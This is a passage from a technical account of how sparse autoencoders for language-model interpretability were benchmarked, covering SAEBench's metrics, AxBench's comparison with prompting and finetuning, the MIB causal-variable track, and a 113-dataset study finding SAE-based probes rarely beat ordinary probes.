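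Marks wrote that, if the result held up, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice, and "a big milestone". He had two doubts about the baselines. The probes depended on a dataset that the researchers had put together, and he saw about a 30% chance that they had been unlucky with it, since good examples of code with and without regular expressions seemed tricky but not impossible to collect. He also wanted someone independent to confirm that a modest change to the prompt wouldn't solve the problem.

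Readers then proposed something simpler than either. Because a program can easily spot a regular expression in code, they suggested checking the output, discarding any block that contains one, and having the model write it again. Whether this takes less compute than steering depends on how many rules the model has to follow. If it breaks a single rule 10% of the time, it needs an average of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 attempts per acceptable answer. With twenty such rules, it needs 1 / 0.9²⁰, or about 8.2 attempts. Benchify's prompt seemed to work for everything except regular expressions, which puts its case near the low end of that range, though nobody had published how often the model used them. Karvonen agreed that this was a strong baseline the team hadn't considered and suspected it would do well. He said they were now looking for problems where string matching can't detect whether the model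 has failed.

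## SAEBench and AxBench, December 2024 to March 2025

By late 2024 researchers had tried SAEs on biographies, biology questions, harmful prompts and regular expressions, but each team had used its own SAEs, task and rules. Nobody could combine the results to tell whether the newer SAE designs were more useful than the old one, or whether any SAE was better than a probe or a well-written prompt. Two teams then built benchmarks, fixed sets of tests with shared data and scoring code. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, two independent researchers, led SAEBench, which came out in a trial version on 10 December 2024 and in full in March 2025. It mostly ranks SAEs against one another. A team from Stanford University and the research group Pr(AI)²R released AxBench in January 2025 to rank SAEs against other methods for the same job.

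### What SAEBench measures

In the trial release, Karvonen and Rager's team listed nine recent SAE designs and asked "how well do any of these improvements actually work?" To find out, the team trained more than 200 SAEs on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M. The seven architectures were the original ReLU design, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (a TopK variant in which the number of active latents can differ from token to token), Gated and P-anneal (which change the ReLU design's structure and loss), and Matryoshka. The team trained each architecture at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity (L0 from about 20 to about 640). All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in their scores should come from the design and not the data. Running all the tests on one SAE takes a little under two hours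 on a single consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup.

*SAEBench* has eight metrics. One is the familiar pair of L0 and loss recovered, which it describes as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

The autointerp metric is simpler than the version from 2023. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. The model then predicts which of 14 new passages will activate the latent. Two are passages that activate it most strongly, two come from the rest of its active range, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that always answered "none of them" would usually get 10 of the 14 right, or 71%, so a score of 75% is only slightly better than giving that answer every time.

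Sparse probing tests whether an SAE has a latent for a concept that people have already labelled. The team took 35 yes-or-no questions from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, whether a text is in a given language, or whether a product review is positive. For each question, the code averages every latent's activation over the passage and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples. It then trains a classifier on those k averages alone. The team used k = 1, 2 and 5 but concentrated on k = 1, where the classifier uses a single latent and can do well only if that latent closely matches the concept.

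For RAVEL, the team reused Huang and colleagues' Cause and Iso scores for cities and Nobel laureates, but chose the latents in a new way. They trained a mask on 7,000 examples to select which latents to swap, so that the swap changes, for example, the country of "Paris" but not its language.

The absorption metric measures a fault that David Chanin and others had described in 2024. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can build the S direction into the "short" latent and leave the general one off for that word. This lowers L0 without making the reconstruction worse. But a researcher who uses the "starts with S" latent as a detector will then miss an arbitrary set of words, which might be 5% of those beginning with S.

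To measure this, the code trains an ordinary linear probe for each first letter and treats its direction as the truth. It finds the SAE's main latents for that letter by sparse probing. Then it looks at words the probe classifies correctly but for which the main latents supply less of the letter's direction than the activation contains. For each such word,

absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

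A latent's contribution is its activation multiplied by how far its direction points along the probe's. If the main latents contribute 1 and other latents contribute 3, absorption is 3/4. Words without the fault count as 0, and the reported score is 1 minus the average, so higher is better.

The team's absorption result reversed between December and March. In December the team reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs, and warned that the field had made the problem worse by adopting TopK and JumpReLU. Before the March release it switched to a better recipe for training ReLU SAEs, which then had the most absorption of all. The team believes the earlier ReLU SAEs had looked good because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired. A badly trained baseline had also produced the wrong ranking in Makelov's first tests.

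### How SHIFT and the unlearning test became metrics

The other three metrics grew out of SHIFT and the unlearning study. SHIFT relies on a person to pick out the latents that concern gender, which nobody can do for 200 SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each latent related to each concept. Its ratings agreed only moderately with the team's own, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

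They then tried leaving out the judge. In this version, the code trains a second probe to detect gender and ranks the latents by their influence on it:

influence = (latent's direction · probe's direction) × (average activation on one gender − average activation on the other)

It switches off the top 20 or so, whatever they mean. Scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81, and the version without it was much faster, so SAEBench uses that one under the name spurious correlation removal (SCR). The score is the share of the possible improvement that the SAE achieves:

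SCR = (accuracy afterwards − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

On this scale, the original SHIFT result without retraining would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The benchmark averages over eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted signal, and four are pairs of Amazon product categories, where the unwanted signal is the reviewer's sentiment.

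This conversion removed the point of SHIFT, which was to work without labels separating gender from profession. The second probe requires those labels, and anyone who had them could train an unbiased classifier directly, without an SAE. SCR measures whether an SAE has gathered a concept into a few latents, which is a reasonable goal, but it no longer tests whether the SAE solves a problem that is hard to solve without one. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they wanted progress metrics for SAEs and weren't trying to improve on existing ways of removing concepts.

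SCR also needs datasets in which two labels can go together. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes that restriction. The code trains one probe for each of several classes, such as five professions, switches off the latents that most support one class, and checks all the probes again:

TPP = average drop in the targeted probe's accuracy − average drop in the other probes' accuracy

If switching off the "dentist" latents cut the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the others' by 2, dentists would add 23 points to the average. (These numbers are invented.)

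Farrell and Lau helped turn their own study into code for the unlearning metric. The program tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE: how rarely a latent must fire on Wikipedia to qualify, how many latents to use, and how far below zero to push them. It discards any combination that leaves the model with 99% or less of its accuracy on unrelated questions, then keeps the one that most lowers accuracy on hazardous biology. Farrell and colleagues had compared their SAEs with the usual method, a form of fine-tuning called RMU, but SAEBench has no RMU score. A reader who hasn't seen the original study therefore can't tell from SAEBench's chart that the best SAE may still be worse at unlearning than RMU.

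In a fourth, later conversion, code from a study of whether SAEs beat other methods became mainly a tool for comparing SAEs with one another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 datasets. Its code is now a package called sae-probes that works on any SAE in a common format. The trial version of the *SAE Bench* software lacked this test, but the current version runs it as a second form of sparse probing, in about five minutes per SAE. The package can still train the ordinary classifiers, but the instructions for the *SAE Probes Benchmark* describe scoring SAEs as its "most standard use".

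### Where SAEBench includes other methods

The team plotted principal component analysis (PCA) alongside the SAEs, treating each component as a latent. For some metrics it added other comparisons:

| Metric | Non-SAE comparison besides PCA |
|---|---|
| L0 and loss recovered | None |
| Autointerp | Neurons and raw activations; SAEs scored clearly higher |
| Sparse probing | The best k entries of the raw activation; 0.65 on Gemma 2 2B, and every SAE scored higher |
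| RAVEL | A supervised method, as an upper mark; 0.87 |
| Absorption | None (a probe supplies the right answer) |
| Unlearning | None |
| SCR | None (an unbiased classifier sets the top of the scale) |
| TPP | None |

SAEs fairly easily beat PCA, neurons and entries of the raw activation, which are other ways of splitting an activation into parts. Cunningham and colleagues had already found this for autointerp in 2023. But an engineer with a classification problem wouldn't use those methods. In a side experiment on Pythia-1B, probing the raw activations gave 94% accuracy, which makes the 0.65 in the table look like a low bar. *SAEBench* reports that baselines outperform SAEs on several of its tasks, and that the team kept those tasks for coverage. The benchmark can therefore show that a new SAE is better than an old one, but not that either is worth using.

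The team also ran a control like the one Adebayo's group had used on saliency maps, comparing SAEs trained on a Pythia-1B model with random weights to SAEs trained on the real model. The random model's SAEs did much worse on sparse probing and SCR, as they should. They did only slightly worse on autointerp, and better on TPP. The team warned against reading much into the TPP result, because probes on a random model start from a lower accuracy. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 audit, concluded on other grounds that nobody should use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs.

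### Matryoshka SAEs

The main finding of *SAEBench* is that gains on the old proxy metrics didn't reliably carry over to the new tests. Its chief example is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues designed to prevent absorption and related faults (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE has to rebuild the activation once, using all its latents. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild it several times, first with only a small group of latents at the start of the list, then with a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the whole list. The loss adds up the errors:

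loss = sum over group sizes m of ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m latents)‖²

Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent just for "Lily" fired instead. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general latent would tend to be in the first group and the "Lily" latent in a later one. If the general latent stayed off for "Lily", the first group's reconstruction would be worse, and the later groups couldn't correct it. Training therefore pushes the early latents to cover broad concepts without gaps and leaves the later ones to add detail. Overall reconstruction is slightly worse, since the early latents can't specialise as freely.

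On the plot of sparsity against loss recovered, the standard comparison in 2024, the Matryoshka SAE came fifth of seven designs at an L0 below 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. But among the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 between about 40 and 200, it was best or nearly best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. It led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. As the number of latents increased from 4,000 to 65,000, its SCR scores generally rose, while those of most other designs fell, probably because concepts split into narrower latents.

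The five designs that researchers had introduced mainly to improve reconstruction (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal) were often hard to tell apart on the new metrics. This is the more damaging result for the old standard, since much of the field's effort in 2024 had gone into the differences between them. The old standard still had some value, because the ReLU design, which had the worst reconstruction, also came last on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Better latents seem to have come with large gains in reconstruction but mostly not with small ones.

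It is less clear how far the Matryoshka result supports a claim about practical use. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to prevent absorption, so a win on that metric is expected. SCR, TPP and RAVEL all reward an SAE for keeping a concept in its own latents, so the five wins are closer to one or two independent pieces of evidence. They don't include unlearning, the metric closest to a real task. The advantage on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model hardly represents concepts like professions, and at an L0 above 200 the design was often no better than the others. SAEBench showed that the old proxy missed something important about SAEs, but most of the metrics it offered instead are also proxies, though better ones.

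### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for controlling language models. People already used prompting and finetuning for this, and interpretability researchers had proposed many alternatives that work on the model's activations, including SAEs, but no benchmark had compared them all on realistic text. AxBench gives every method the same concepts and tests whether it can detect each concept in a passage (concept detection) and make the model write about it (steering).

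Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, has an automatically written description of each *Gemma Scope* latent. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from these descriptions, sampling 500 for each of four layers, two each in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Every concept therefore has a suitable latent, provided its description is right.

GPT-4o mini then classifies each concept as belonging with ordinary text, code or mathematics. It produces the 72 positive examples by answering instructions of that type while working the concept in. The 72 negative examples are plain answers from the model that the researchers want to steer. Each example costs less than $0.00006 to make, so the 144 training examples for a concept cost less than a cent. The test set of about 72 examples also has harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, such as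 a passage that mentions a dental bridge when the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge.

A detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random positive passage above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

For steering, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept while the method is at work. A language model acting as judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

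score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question gets zero. This matters because stronger steering usually makes the answer worse. Each activation-based method was tested at 14 strengths on half the instructions, and the best of those strengths was then scored on the other half.

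### What competed with the SAEs

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the researchers put that prompt before the instruction. The three finetuning methods were full finetuning, which trains all the model's weights, LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations. Difference-in-means, which researchers commonly use for steering, subtracts the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones.

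The team's own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering. It scores each token by how far the token's activation points along that direction. During training, the method adds the direction, scaled by the strongest detection scores in the passage, to the model's activations and adjusts it to make the model more likely to write the positive examples. A direction therefore has to both detect and steer well to do well in training.

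The researchers used existing SAEs from *Gemma Scope*. In the standard test, they used the latent that Neuronpedia's description was based on. In a second version, they ignored the descriptions and chose whichever latent best separated the labelled training examples. The table gives the scores for both layers of each model. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and detection scores from 0 to 1.

| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B |
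|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698, 0.731 | 1.075, 1.072 | 0.910, 0.921 | 0.940, 0.943 |
| Finetuning, LoReFT | 0.701, 0.722 | 0.777, 0.764 | – | – |
| Finetuning, all weights | 0.637, 0.714 | – | – | – |
| Finetuning, LoRA | 0.637, 0.641 | 0.602, 0.580 | – | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633, 0.509 | 0.630, 0.401 | 0.952, 0.965 | 0.966, 0.869 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297, 0.178 | 0.322, 0.158 | 0.948, 0.946 | 0.955, 0.921 |
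| Linear probe | 0.095, 0.091 | 0.108, 0.099 | 0.940, 0.946 | 0.933, 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.177, 0.151 | 0.191, 0.140 | 0.735, 0.755 | 0.631, 0.659 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.166, 0.132 | 0.186, 0.143 | 0.924, 0.911 | 0.924, 0.907 |

On steering, SAEs scored about a fifth as high as prompting on average, and lower than plain difference-in-means at every layer. Prompting, unlike SAEs, improved a lot on the larger model. The paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, fairly describes these results. But SAEs steered better than linear probes, which were among the best detectors, and better than several other methods that had labelled data. SAEs ranked in the middle of the activation-based methods, most of which steered badly.

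The detection scores are harder to interpret. When the researchers chose latents using labelled examples, the SAE's average rose from 0.695 to 0.917, not far below the 0.942 of difference-in-means. Much of the failure therefore lay in the descriptions, because the SAE often had a latent that detected the concept well, but a different latent had the matching description. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor performance. This is a weak defence for anyone who wants to look up a concept and use its latent, since they would rely on the descriptions to find it. Choosing latents with labels also gives up the main attraction of an SAE, which is that it doesn't need labels.

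The synthetic data may also have made detection too easy. A classifier that only counts words averaged 0.914, almost the same as the better SAE version. Wu and colleagues attributed this to statistical patterns in text written by language models. The 2B model's SAEs were at a disadvantage in steering because Google DeepMind had trained them on the version of the model without instruction training. Other researchers challenged the SAE steering results in 2026.

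Every baseline in the table starts with the concept's name or with examples of it. AxBench therefore tests SAEs as a tool for controlling a model using a concept chosen in advance, and its results gave little reason to use an SAE for that purpose. It also used only one family of SAEs, so it couldn't show whether a design that did better on SAEBench would have come any closer to the baselines.

### What MIB found about SAEs

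In April 2025 a third team released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argued that building a benchmark means taking a position on what matters in a field, and theirs was that an interpretability method should find the parts of a model that cause its behaviour. One of its two tracks covers circuits, the pathways through a model that carry out a task. The other, the causal-variable track, includes SAEs. Atticus Geiger and Jing Huang had also worked on AxBench, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

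The causal-variable track starts from a guess about how a model solves a problem. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 may represent whether to carry a one. If part of the activation holds that variable, copying that part from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect.

All the methods that need to select features use the same procedure, a mask that learns from training data which features to swap. The researchers applied it to the latents of ready-made SAEs, to principal components, and to the model's neurons, meaning the plain entries of the activation. They also tested a supervised method, distributed alignment search, which learns its own directions for each variable, and a crude baseline that swaps the whole activation. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged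 over layers:

| Features | Position of the right answer | Letter of the right answer | City's continent | City's country | City's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 | 88 | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Neurons | 63 | 82 | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Principal components | 64 | 78 | 63 | 47 | 50 |
| SAE latents | 54 | 70 | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| Whole activation | 43 | 63 | 48 | 49 | 45 |

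The first two columns are for multiple-choice science questions, and the other three use data from RAVEL. The supervised method scored highest, as expected, because its training directly maximises the score. More surprisingly, the SAE latents were no better than neurons, which SAEs were supposed to improve on. For the carried-one variable, no method on Gemma did better than chance, and the model may not represent that variable at all.

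This is in some ways a cleaner test than AxBench. The mask is trained with the same supervision whatever the type of feature, and the test doesn't use automatic descriptions, so bad labels can't explain the SAEs' scores. But the score only counts successful swaps. It doesn't measure whether a person can interpret the latents, and a mask over neurons can succeed with a set that nobody can interpret. Mueller and colleagues also hadn't searched exhaustively for the best settings of any method. They drew the suitably narrow conclusion that the results challenge the usefulness of SAEs for finding variables that researchers have already specified.

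### What the benchmarks made normal

SAEBench changed what people expect in a paper about a new SAE. The *SAE Bench* instructions advise researchers to train several SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200 and compare them with similar SAEs of existing designs, because many of the scores rise or fall with sparsity alone. The team supplies SAEs and scores for that comparison. By December 2025, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) could justify building on the Matryoshka design by citing its SAEBench results, even though Matryoshka SAEs were no better at reconstruction than rival designs. The 2026 audit calls SAEBench the de facto standard, but that standard doesn't require researchers to compare an SAE with methods that could be used instead of one.

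MIB made it easier for outsiders to submit any method, SAE or not, on equal terms. It has public leaderboards, and its test set is hidden so nobody can tune a method to the answers. The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models built a competition on it the same year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using non-linear methods to find features improved substantially on the causal-variable track.

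AxBench set the more demanding precedent for SAEs by comparing them directly with prompting. Its data covers the 500 concepts in each main test and all 16,000 or so in a *Gemma Scope* list, and anyone can add a method. Marks had asked for this kind of comparison in 2024, and researchers who steered a model with a latent now had a public score for prompting to compare against.

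## The 113-dataset probing study, February 2025

AxBench tested concept detection where labelled examples were easy to obtain. Detection is harder when examples are few or some are mislabelled, and Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, two MATS fellows at MIT working with Nanda, thought an SAE might help in those conditions. They led a study that compared ordinary probes with probes built on SAE latents across 113 datasets. Nanda was the senior author, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Max Tegmark advised. They found that SAEs mostly did not help. The team released the study in February 2025 and published it that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

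Until then, there had been little evidence for or against the usefulness of SAEs on real tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of three papers in which an SAE had helped with such a task, including SHIFT and Tilde Research's work on regular expressions, and each studied one example in detail. They knew of only two that reported an SAE failing to help, one of them Farrell's on unlearning.

Kantamneni and Engels's first results had been encouraging. In a two-week sprint a few months earlier, they had tried about 60 datasets, and SAE probes beat the best ordinary method 27% of the time. The figure was 35% with fewer than 34 training examples, and higher still with many wrong labels. But they wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) that several times, when a result favoured SAEs, they looked hard for a stronger baseline or a fairer comparison, and most or all of the advantage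 disappeared. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!"

### Why an SAE might help a probe

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has to learn about 3,500 weights, one for each number in the activation. With plenty of clean examples, it learns them well. An SAE can't add information, because it computes its latents from the same activation, and it loses some information in the process. The team therefore expected SAE probes to do slightly worse under ordinary conditions.

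Researchers hoped SAE probes would do better when the data are too poor to determine 3,500 weights. With ten examples, many directions separate the two classes perfectly, and most have little to do with the concept. If the SAE already has a latent for the concept, the probe only needs to find it among a handful of candidates. This built-in preference for some solutions over others is called an inductive bias.

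The same reasoning covers the other hard cases. If only 5% of the examples are positive, the probe again has few positive examples to learn from. If some labels are wrong, a probe with thousands of weights can fit the errors, but a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences will still fire on them regardless of the labels. If the test data differ in kind from the training data, an ordinary probe may fail because it relied on something that only accompanied the concept in training, whereas a latent for the concept should still work. These conditions are common in practice. For instance, a researcher who notices a rare behaviour in a model may have only a few examples of it.

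### The probes and their competitors

Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a passage contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard for anyone, such as whether a *New York Times* headline ran on the front page, or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. Kantamneni and Engels chose a wide range to avoid testing SAEs only on tasks where they were likely to do well.

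To build an SAE probe, the team ran Gemma 2 9B on each text, took the last token's activation at layer 20, and encoded it with an SAE from *Gemma Scope*. As in *SAEBench*, they kept the k latents whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then trained a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, on those latents' activations. They used k = 16 for a probe that would be easy to read and might overfit less, and k = 128 for accuracy.

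A preliminary test of all the *Gemma Scope* SAEs at that layer showed that width hardly mattered, while SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes. So for most of the study the team used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents). The team acknowledged that choosing them by test scores leaked a little information. This leak would have favoured the SAEs.

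The five baselines all worked on the raw activation:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression after principal component analysis had reduced the activation to at most 100 numbers
- k-nearest neighbours, which gives a text the majority label of the training texts most similar to it
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network.

The team tried ten settings of each and kept the best. Plain logistic regression won most often. Scores are AUROCs, as in AxBench.

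### The Quiver of Arrows

A method that wins 27% of the time is useful only if a practitioner can tell beforehand when to use it. Engels devised a test of this, which the team named the Quiver of Arrows. The quiver is the set of methods available to the practitioner, and the SAE probes are new arrows.

For each dataset, the team first trained the five baselines and scored them on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. They picked the baseline with the best validation score and recorded how it did on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the set and went through the same steps again. The value of having SAE probes is

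gain = test score of the method picked with SAE probes in the set − test score of the method picked without them

averaged over all the datasets. Here is an example with one baseline, one SAE probe and three datasets. All the numbers are invented.

| Dataset | Baseline, validation | Baseline, test | SAE probe, validation | SAE probe, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
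| C | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner uses the baseline on all three datasets, for an average test score of (0.88 + 0.85 + 0.76) / 3 = 0.83. With it, the practitioner chooses the method with the higher validation score on each dataset, which is the baseline on A and the SAE probe on B and C. The average test score is then (0.88 + 0.80 + 0.78) / 3 = 0.82. Adding the SAE probe lowers the average slightly, even though it has the better test score on two of the three datasets.

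Now suppose a researcher takes the higher test score in each row. The average becomes (0.92 + 0.85 + 0.78) / 3 = 0.85, an apparent gain of 0.02. But nobody deploying a probe can choose it by test scores. Taking the higher score also can't produce a loss, because a new method is ignored where it does badly and counted where it scores well by luck, so adding almost any method would look like progress.

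Kantamneni and Engels had made this mistake with some of their noisiest datasets. They were excited to see SAEs win there, but they had been looking at the best test scores. When they chose by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably pick the better method, and they concluded that the wins had probably been luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues noted a bias in the design. Three SAEs and two values of k make six SAE probes, and the more probes there are, the more likely it is that one will do well on the validation data by chance and then do worse on the test data. This doesn't explain the result, though, because SAE probes also had lower average scores than logistic regression when the team compared the two directly.

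### Results in each regime

| Regime | What the team did | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Quiver | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver | No gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 19 ratios, from 5% to 95% positive | Quiver | No gain |
| Wrong labels | 11 levels, from none to half of the labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No gain |
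| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Often worse |

The last two rows don't use the quiver because it depends on validation data that resemble the test data. The validation score doesn't reliably predict the test score when the validation set has wrong labels or the test texts are of a different kind.

Under standard conditions, the team selected an SAE probe by validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. In the harder regimes they did so on up to 40, so the lack of gain isn't due to SAE probes going unselected. With very few examples, several methods often scored perfectly on validation, and the team broke these ties in favour of the SAE. If SAE probes had been better at learning from a handful of examples, this rule should have made that advantage visible.

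The team repeated the first four tests on Llama 3.1 8B with one SAE from Llama Scope, another public collection. They again found no average gain, although SAE probes did unusually well on a few datasets. The replication is weaker evidence than the main study because it used only one SAE, with an L0 of 55, which is low for this purpose.

SAEs did worst when the test data differed from the training data. The team trained probes in the normal way and tested them on 300 altered examples per dataset. Some datasets had test examples in another language, others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used existing harder versions of standard language tests. For this test, the team used an SAE with an L0 of 114, rather than the highest available, because it was the one with published descriptions of its latents. This choice may have hurt the SAE's results.

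The descriptions showed what had gone wrong on the "living room" task. One latent, described as firing on mentions of living rooms or parlours, detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, but its score fell to 0.64 on French text. When the team had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one, so it was closer to a latent for an English expression than for a concept.

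The team also tried to improve the SAE probes on shifted data by removing latents that seemed spurious. OpenAI's o1 read the descriptions of the eight leading latents for a task and ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but didn't help on a third. These gains were small compared with the loss from the shift. The ranking also wasn't very reliable. On the French texts, the latent that scored best of the eight was the one o1 had ranked last, which was described as relating to laboratory equipment.

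Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had found the reverse in 2024, when their SAE showed its clearest advantage on translated prompts. They studied one topic and included extra text about it in their SAEs' training data, so both results can be right. But SAEs evidently do not generally provide robustness to new kinds of data, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind soon reported another such failure in detecting harmful requests.

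### Eight designs compared

SAE designs had steadily improved the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, and Kantamneni and Engels hoped that newer designs would at least make better probes than older ones. They used SAEs that the SAEBench team had trained on Gemma 2 2B, in eight designs ranging from the original ReLU version (October 2023) to Matryoshka (December 2024).

With k = 16 and standard conditions, later designs scored slightly higher on average, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the scores varied by much more than the apparent improvement. Results in the other regimes were similar. A year of better reconstruction hadn't produced an obvious benefit on this task, though with only eight designs to compare, the study could easily have missed a modest one. SAEBench found much the same for most of its own tests, and Subhash and Josh concluded that researchers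 should try training SAEs directly for usefulness or interpretability, even if reconstruction got slightly worse.

### Reading the whole text instead of the last token

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and the MIT team wanted to know why its own probes showed none. One possible reason was that the Anthropic result came from a single dataset. Another was that the Anthropic team had used the whole prompt, taking each latent's highest value on any token, a step called max-pooling.

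Max-pooling suits latents because a latent's highest value shows whether its concept came up anywhere in the text, even if the last token gives no sign of it. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had also max-pooled the raw activations to make the comparison even, but a single dimension of an activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value isn't informative.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling with k = 128 on a random sample of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten the last-token baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. With max-pooling, that share rose to 19.6%, which at first suggested that SAEs had an advantage.

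Then the team built a baseline that could also use the whole text. Their attention probe learns two directions, q and v:

output = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation on token t. The direction v measures how much a token indicates the concept, as in an ordinary linear probe. The direction q scores each token's relevance, and the softmax function converts those scores into weights that sum to 1. The probe can therefore learn to give most tokens little weight and rely on the few that matter. When classifying whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, it scored 0.872, compared with 0.780 for the last-token probe and at most 0.805 for any SAE probe.

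When the baselines included this attention probe, and validation scores determined whether each side used the last token or the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The team described the sample as 60 datasets, but the paper lists scores for 46, and the three win rates correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Some of the SAE's leads over the attention probe were tiny, such as 0.853 to 0.851 on recognising happy tweets. More than half of the SAE advantage from whole texts came from comparing a method that could read the whole text with one that couldn't, though some of the advantage remained.

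### Looking for faults in the data

An SAE probe comes with descriptions of the latents it uses, which an ordinary probe lacks. The team got their most promising results by using these descriptions to look for problems in the datasets.

One dataset mixes human writing with text from ChatGPT. A single latent separated the two with a score of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team checked the last tokens and found that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Any probe could use this accidental difference without learning anything about AI writing.

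Kantamneni and Engels at first believed that only an SAE could have revealed the flaw. As a sanity check, Nanda suggested running the ordinary logistic regression probe over a large collection of unrelated text to see which tokens it responded to most. To their surprise, this also revealed the flaw, as the probe's strongest responses over about 2.8 million tokens were mostly to punctuation.

The other case was CoLA, a widely used set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. It fired on some plainly ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". The team asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority view as correct. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. The dataset's creators had consulted linguistics students, who disagreed with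 13% of the labels.

Logistic regression also exposed bad labels, including the one for "In front of them happen", and "An example of these substances be tobacco" was in both methods' top five. But the SAE kept some advantage in resisting wrong labels, as the team had hoped. On the sentences that the language models considered mislabelled, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, and that probe was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

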